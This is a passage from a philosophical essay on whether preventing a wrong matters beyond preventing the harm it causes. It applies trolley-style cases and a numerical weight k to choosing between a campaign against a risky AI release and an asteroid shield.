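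A third possibility is that we should care about other people's moral records. This would explain why it seems better to talk someone out of a wrong than to lock him in a room, since changing his mind for moral reasons improves his record and merely being stopped may not. However, Segev notes that people want the bystander to intervene even if somebody has coerced the killer into pushing, even though the act would then hardly count against him.

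He also finds that the intuition is weaker in other cases. Suppose someone is about to tell a lie that will do no good and no harm. Even if the lie is wrong, it would be unreasonable to let a third person get hurt to prevent it. Doggett (2020), in *Letting Others Do Wrong*, gives a similar example. Alicia is about to kick you in the shins, and you can stop her only by triggering her fatal heart condition, so you obviously have to put up with the kick.

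Doggett gives several reasons why people may let others do wrong. Intervening can restrict the wrongdoer's autonomy, damage a friendship, achieve nothing, or take over the life of the person who keeps intervening. A bystander to a dangerous AI release could sometimes argue that intervening would achieve nothing if, for instance, a rival would release the same thing a week later. Respect for the company's autonomy is a much poorer excuse, as it would be for someone who let a friend abuse children. But these reasons can't account for Segev's harmless lie, because there the reason not to intervene is an injury to somebody else. The natural explanation is that preventing the lie is worth very little.

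### Wrongs that lead to the best outcome

*Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (Mogensen 2016) defends the conclusion that Segev finds unsettling. An optimific wrong is a wrong act with the best available outcome, such as pushing the man. Mogensen compares two bystanders. One could pull a hiker off the tracks, although his body would stop the trolley before it reached the five. The other could stop someone from pushing the hiker there. In either case, intervening saves one person and lets five die. If the first bystander may leave the hiker where he is, then the second may allow the push, unless its wrongness is itself a reason to prevent it.

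To resist the argument this way, a person would have to hold that there is some reason to prevent any wrong act, apart from the harm to its victim. Mogensen thinks it would be a mistake to value preventing wrongs in this way.

In *Preventing Optimific Wrongings*, Sinclair (2016) agrees with part of this. He thinks that people do not generally do wrong by failing to prevent such acts, but he argues that in key cases they may not hold back because doing so will lead to the best outcome. A bystander who lets the push happen so that the five will be saved treats the hiker's death as a convenient way to save them, while one who lets it happen because she is busy rescuing someone else does not. Sinclair also questions the comparison, suggesting that it may be wrong to leave the hiker on the tracks too. He argues that even someone who disagrees can consistently think that a bystander must stop the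 push.

Sinclair and Mogensen both discuss wrongs that produce the best outcome, so the reason to prevent the wrong conflicts with the reason to save the most lives. In the worked example, both reasons favor preventing the release, because it benefits nobody and may kill eight billion people. Sinclair's point about a bystander's grounds for holding back therefore has little relevance, since holding back would not allow a good outcome. Mogensen's point still matters. Someone who would choose the campaign over an equally good asteroid shield because the campaign prevents a wrong is claiming that preventing the wrong has value beyond preventing the deaths.

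A person could make that claim without accepting the principle Mogensen rejects, which covers every wrong act. They could think there is an extra reason to prevent unjustified killings but not harmless lies.

But some real releases might be optimific wrongs. Suppose Bostrom is right that building superintelligence would give people alive today much longer lives on average, but that taking this gamble without their permission would still wrong them. A campaigner who stopped the release would then resemble the bystander with the drink, because she would be preventing a wrong but making the expected outcome worse. If Mogensen is right, she is permitted to let the company go ahead.

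### When only the neighbour knows that the chamber is empty

To find out how much the wrong itself matters, we need a case in which it occurs without the harm. Suppose A has spun the cylinder and is about to fire at B, who is asleep. The neighbour can see from where she stands that the chamber is empty, but A can't. She also knows that A will never play again and that B will never find out. She can stop A, but she knows that no one will be hurt if she doesn't.

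On the harm-based view, A is culpable but is not about to wrong anyone, so B has no complaint for the neighbour to prevent. If the neighbour could instead catch a stranger who is about to trip and bruise his knee, she should do that.

On the completed-wrong view, her answer depends on what kind of risk can wrong a person. The objective risk to B is zero, because it is already settled that the gun won't fire. If only objective risk can wrong B, the neighbour has nothing to prevent. But A is about to impose an evidence-relative risk of death of one in six. If that kind of risk can wrong B, A will wrong B just as Beth wrongs Adam with her blank round, and the neighbour has a reason to stop him.

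Many people would probably act on that reason and let the stranger bruise his knee. They might do the same to stop someone from secretly reading a friend's diary. Their reaction to the revolver case may come partly from not quite believing that the chamber is empty, since it is hard to picture a man aiming a revolver at a sleeper without sensing danger. If the stranger were about to fall downstairs and break an arm, it would be much harder to justify leaving him in order to stop a click that hurts no one.

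This is a fair test only if the injury happens to a stranger. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) describes a case in which Alma is about to use up resources in a way that is seriously wrong. Someone can stop her by inflicting the same harm on either her or Bea, who is not involved. Bowen and Goodrich think that this person should obviously harm Alma, because her conduct makes her liable to defensive harm, meaning that such harm would not wrong her. Similarly, people might be happy for A to get a bruise in the struggle for the gun, but that would show only that A has less of a complaint about bruises than other people have.

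It isn't obvious that A is liable, though. Many philosophers think someone is liable to defensive harm only if he would otherwise wrong somebody, so A would not be liable if the harm-based view is correct. Bowen and Goodrich want to replace this condition with a looser one, that the act must be impermissible all things considered. They judge permissibility by the full facts, on which firing an empty chamber at a sleeper seems harmless, but they say their argument doesn't depend on doing so. If we judge A's act by his own evidence, it is impermissible, and he could be liable to some force even if the chamber is empty and he would not have wronged B.

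The neighbour could also tell A that the chamber is empty. As with Beth's blank, this would remove the evidence-relative risk without changing the gun. If only that kind of risk can wrong B, the neighbour would prevent the wrong even if A believed her and then pulled the trigger.

The same could happen with an AI release. Suppose a researcher has a proof, which the company could not have discovered for itself, that a model is harmless. The company thinks the model has a 5% chance of killing everyone and is determined to release it regardless. If she publishes her proof before the release, she prevents a wrong against each of eight billion people without saving any of them. If we set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as sparing people years of worry, a donor who paid for the proof instead of the asteroid shield would be giving up a chance to save lives in order to improve the company's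 evidence.

### Intervening for the wrongdoer's sake

The neighbour might also want to stop A for A's own good. Sinclair, crediting Iason Gabriel, mentions that the moral harm wrongdoers do to themselves might be a further reason to prevent wrongs.

Brownlee (2019) builds her argument in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker* on this idea. She begins with a story in which the Dalai Lama was asked what he would do if a man came at him with a gun, and said he would shoot the man in the knees and then comfort him. Brownlee thinks committing a terrible wrong is very bad for the wrongdoer, because people can't flourish while doing evil. She cites Philippa Foot on Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered people for years without being caught. Foot remarks that it would be unnatural to say that anyone who unwittingly helped them carry on had benefited them.

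An attacker is therefore somebody in need of help, and other people have a duty to stop him if they can do so without disabling him or making too great a sacrifice. They have this duty even if the victim doesn't want to be saved. In one of Brownlee's cases, Ali is suicidal and lets Bo kill her when she could easily have fended him off. Brownlee thinks Ali failed in a duty to Bo, who is now a killer and may spend much of his life in prison. If the only way to stop an attacker is to disable or kill him, other people may still do it for the attacker's sake, but they don't have to.

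Brownlee has to answer an example from Jeff McMahan. We can either prevent someone from pushing an innocent person off a cliff, or prevent another innocent person from accidentally walking off a cliff and also save someone else's leg. McMahan accepts that we have reasons to prevent the murder beyond saving the victim, since murder defiles the murderer and is a bad thing to happen in the world. But he thinks it would be perverse to let someone lose a leg for those reasons.

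Brownlee answers with a case in which somebody is about to rape an unconscious woman who will never find out. Brownlee is certain that we should prevent the rape even if it means a third person accidentally loses a leg. She concludes that a wrong can be worse than a serious injury even when its victim suffers no harm.

Her verdict is very plausible, but we can learn less from it about risk. The rape counts as a harmless wrong only because Brownlee assumes, for the example, that harm is the conscious experience of injury. Many people would say the rapist harms the woman whether or not she ever knows. He also invades her body, whereas A only risked putting a bullet in B's. Someone who holds the harm-based view of risk can agree with Brownlee about the rape and still think the neighbour should catch the stranger.

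Even a defender of the harm-based view has some reason to stop A for A's own sake, since A is culpable whatever the chamber contains. But snatching the gun would not do A much good, because he has already decided to gamble with B's life and wasn't going to kill anyone. The neighbour would help him more by persuading him that the game was wrong, which fits Segev's observation about moral records.

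In the worked example, the wrongdoers' own good can add very little, because there are so few of them. Suppose a thousand people share responsibility for the release. A campaign with a 20% chance of success saves 200 of them, in expectation, from doing something terrible. Even if doing it were as bad for each of them as dying, that would add the equivalent of only 200 deaths to the 80 million. Brownlee would count more people, because she thinks citizens have an interest in their country not committing horrific wrongs. But an ordinary citizen's share in a company's release is presumably slight. Brownlee is inclined to think there is more reason to prevent wrongful catastrophes than natural ones, but she adds that saving lives comes first when the numbers are large.

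Brownlee and McMahan agree that wrongs also tend to have worse consequences than accidents. A murder can lead to a trial, a prison sentence, and misery for two families. Segev adds that crime causes more anxiety than misfortune does. These are good reasons for a city to spend more on preventing murders than on preventing equally deadly falls. If an AI system killed everyone, though, there would be no trials and no grieving families. The remaining side effects would mostly come before then, for example if one company's reckless release went unpunished and encouraged other companies to try the same.

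### Giving the wrong a number

Let a wrongful death count as much as 1 + *k* natural deaths. If *k* is zero, only the deaths matter. If *k* is 1, preventing one unjustified killing is as important as saving two people from a falling rock.

On the harm-based view, the campaign, the safety work and the late defence each avert 80 million expected wrongful deaths. Each is therefore worth (1 + *k*) × 80 million, while the asteroid shield is worth 80 million. This assumes that someone is responsible for the deaths. Sinclair cites a dispute among philosophers about whether human beings are always responsible for what autonomous machines do, or whether sometimes nobody is. If nobody were responsible for what an AI system did, the people it killed might be more like victims of an asteroid. But a company that knowingly releases a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone can hardly deny all responsibility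 for the deaths.

On the completed-wrong view, the extra weight applies to the exposure. Suppose exposing one person to an unjustified risk of death counts as *k* times that risk. At a 5% risk, the release would wrong eight billion people, with a total weight of *k* × 400 million. The campaign has a 20% chance of preventing all of this, and the safety work removes one percentage point of risk from each person, so each is worth *k* × 80 million. The late defence removes none of the exposure, because nobody foresaw that defence at the time of the release. The table leaves out the possibility that killing is a further wrong.

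| Effort | Harm-based view | Completed wrong that weighs *k* times the risk | Completed wrong with a fixed weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | (1 + *k*) × 80 million | (1 + *k*) × 80 million | 80 million + *w* × 1.6 billion |
| Safety work | (1 + *k*) × 80 million | (1 + *k*) × 80 million | 80 million |
| Late defence | (1 + *k*) × 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Asteroid shield | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |

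If the weight of the wrong scales with the risk, and *k* is the same on both views, a donor can choose among the campaign, the safety work and the asteroid shield without deciding between the views. The views disagree only about the late defence, and they disagree less if killing counts as a further wrong.

This agreement disappears if each wrong has a fixed weight, whatever the size of the risk. Suppose each wrong counts as a twentieth of a death. The 1.6 billion wrongs that the campaign averts in expectation then count as 80 million deaths. Added to the 80 million expected deaths it averts directly, they bring the campaign's value to 160 million. The safety work is worth only half as much, because the company still wrongs everyone by imposing a 4% risk. Like a simple count of wrongs, a fixed weight also favours campaigning against the less dangerous of two releases when either campaign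 would avert the same number of deaths.

A smaller fixed weight has the same problem at lower risks. Suppose each wrong counts as only a thousandth of a death, and an unjustified release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Stopping it would avert 8,000 expected deaths, but the wrongs to the eight billion people put at risk would count as another eight million deaths. The expected deaths would then be only about a thousandth of the reason to stop the release, which is hard to believe.

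### How large the extra weight would have to be

Suppose the asteroid shield is cheaper, so that the donor's money would avert 100 million expected deaths through the shield but 80 million through the campaign. The campaign is the better choice only if (1 + *k*) × 80 million is more than 100 million, so *k* has to be greater than 0.25. If the shield averts twice as many deaths as the campaign, *k* has to be greater than 1, and if it averts ten times as many, greater than 9.

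Segev gives an example that suggests *k* is small. A bystander can prevent either a wrongful attack that will cost one person an arm or an accident that will cost another person an arm and a finger. Segev thinks the bystander should prevent the accident. If so, the wrongness of the attack counts for less than the loss of a finger. If losing a finger is a tenth as bad as losing an arm, *k* is below 0.1.

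McMahan's cliff case sets a similar limit. If it would be perverse to prevent the murder instead of both the accidental death and the loss of a leg, then *k* is less than the badness of losing a leg divided by the badness of dying. Brownlee would object that the wrong counts for more than this, and people who share her reaction to the rape case may agree. But to put *k* above 1, someone would have to make the much more extreme judgement that preventing one murder is better than saving two people from accidental deaths, even setting aside every further consequence of the murder.

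With *k* at 0.1, the campaign is worth as much as averting 88 million deaths. The donor should choose it over a shield that averts 87 million deaths for the same money, but not over one that averts 89 million. Nobody can estimate either figure that precisely. The campaign's value is proportional to the risk it might prevent, so the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for slow and rapid AI progress could alone change that value fivefold.

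The neighbour's choice gives a tighter limit, though only on the completed-wrong view. On A's own evidence, he exposes B to a one-in-six risk of death, so the wrong should weigh as much as *k*/6 of a death. Suppose a bruise is a millionth as bad as death and a broken arm a thousandth as bad. If the neighbour should let the stranger be bruised, but not let his arm be broken, to prevent the wrong, then *k* is between six millionths and six thousandths. The wrongs of exposure that the campaign prevents would then count for as much as between 480 and 480,000 deaths. The upper figure is still enormous, but only 0.6% of 80 million.

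A defender of the completed-wrong view could respond by giving up the claim that the weight always varies with the risk. Or she could say that a wrong counts for little when it causes no harm, but makes any death that follows considerably worse. Most of *k* would then come from the killing rather than the exposure, which brings her close to the harm-based view about what a bystander should do.

The harmless model leads to a similar result. On the evidence-relative version of the completed-wrong view, publishing the proof before the release is worth *k* × 400 million, because it removes the whole 5% risk that the company would otherwise impose. If *k* were 1, publishing it would be as important as saving 400 million people. Anyone who thinks the donor should build the asteroid shield instead must set *k* below 0.2.

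These limits apply to how much preventing a wrong adds to a bystander's reasons, not to how serious the company's wrong is or how strong its own reason is not to release the model. Most people who believe in constraints think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, which suggests that the reason against killing is much stronger than the reason to save a life. Segev's puzzle arises because someone who has a chance to stop the killer doesn't automatically have an equally strong reason to do so.

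### Counting the same deaths twice

There is also a reason to doubt that *k* should be above zero. Suppose the release is wrong because it may kill people. The donor has already counted those deaths in the 80 million, so if she adds something for the wrong and measures the wrong by the same deaths, she seems to count them twice.

The objection is most serious for Unificationists, who explain the wrong of risking a death by the wrong of killing. When the neighbour sees that the chamber is empty, she knows that the death that made the game wrong will not happen. She can still say that A acts wrongly, but it is less clear why she should care about preventing his act. One could reply that the size of a harm can matter in two ways without double counting. If a thief takes a hundred dollars, the owner is a hundred dollars poorer, and the thief has also violated her rights more seriously than if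 he had taken ten. But this reply works only if the violation matters for some reason besides the loss.

Explanations based on disrespect or domination supply such a reason. A's treating B's life as a toy is different from B's chance of dying, so the neighbour can care about both. But as with the safety work, disrespect and domination hardly shrink when the risk does. If the wrong's weight hardly changes with the risk either, then each wrong has a nearly fixed weight, and stopping a one-in-a-million release again becomes far more important than the deaths it threatens.

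The weight of the wrong could rise with the risk, but less than proportionally. Someone who accepts a 5% chance of killing everyone shows more disregard than someone who accepts a one-in-a-million chance, but not 50,000 times as much. This view would avoid counting the deaths twice without treating every tiny imposition as a grave wrong. It would also mean that the safety work in the worked example prevents less wrongdoing than the campaign, though both save the same number of people.

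*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises a related doubt. It asks why killing a man named Wilfred should be so much worse than letting him die, if he has no reason to care which happens. Suppose an avalanche will crush Wilfred while a bystander looks on, and the bystander either caused it or didn't. Wilfred would give up nothing he values to have it one way rather than the other. Someone who spent money to make sure the avalanche was natural would be doing him no favour and should give the money to Wilfred's children instead.

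One could say that Wilfred does have a reason to care, because he would be wronged in one case and not in the other. The essay calls this circular as an explanation of why killing is worse. It isn't circular for the donor, who already accepts that the release would wrong people and wants to know only how much that should matter to her. She can ask the people at risk how much they would give up to avoid being wronged.

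If *k* is 0.1, a person should be indifferent between a 5% chance of dying because of a reckless company and a 5.5% chance of dying because of an asteroid. If *k* is 1, she should accept up to a 10% chance from the asteroid to avoid the 5% chance from the company. Some people might accept the first trade on principle, but very few would double their own and their children's chance of dying so that the risk came from an asteroid instead of a company.
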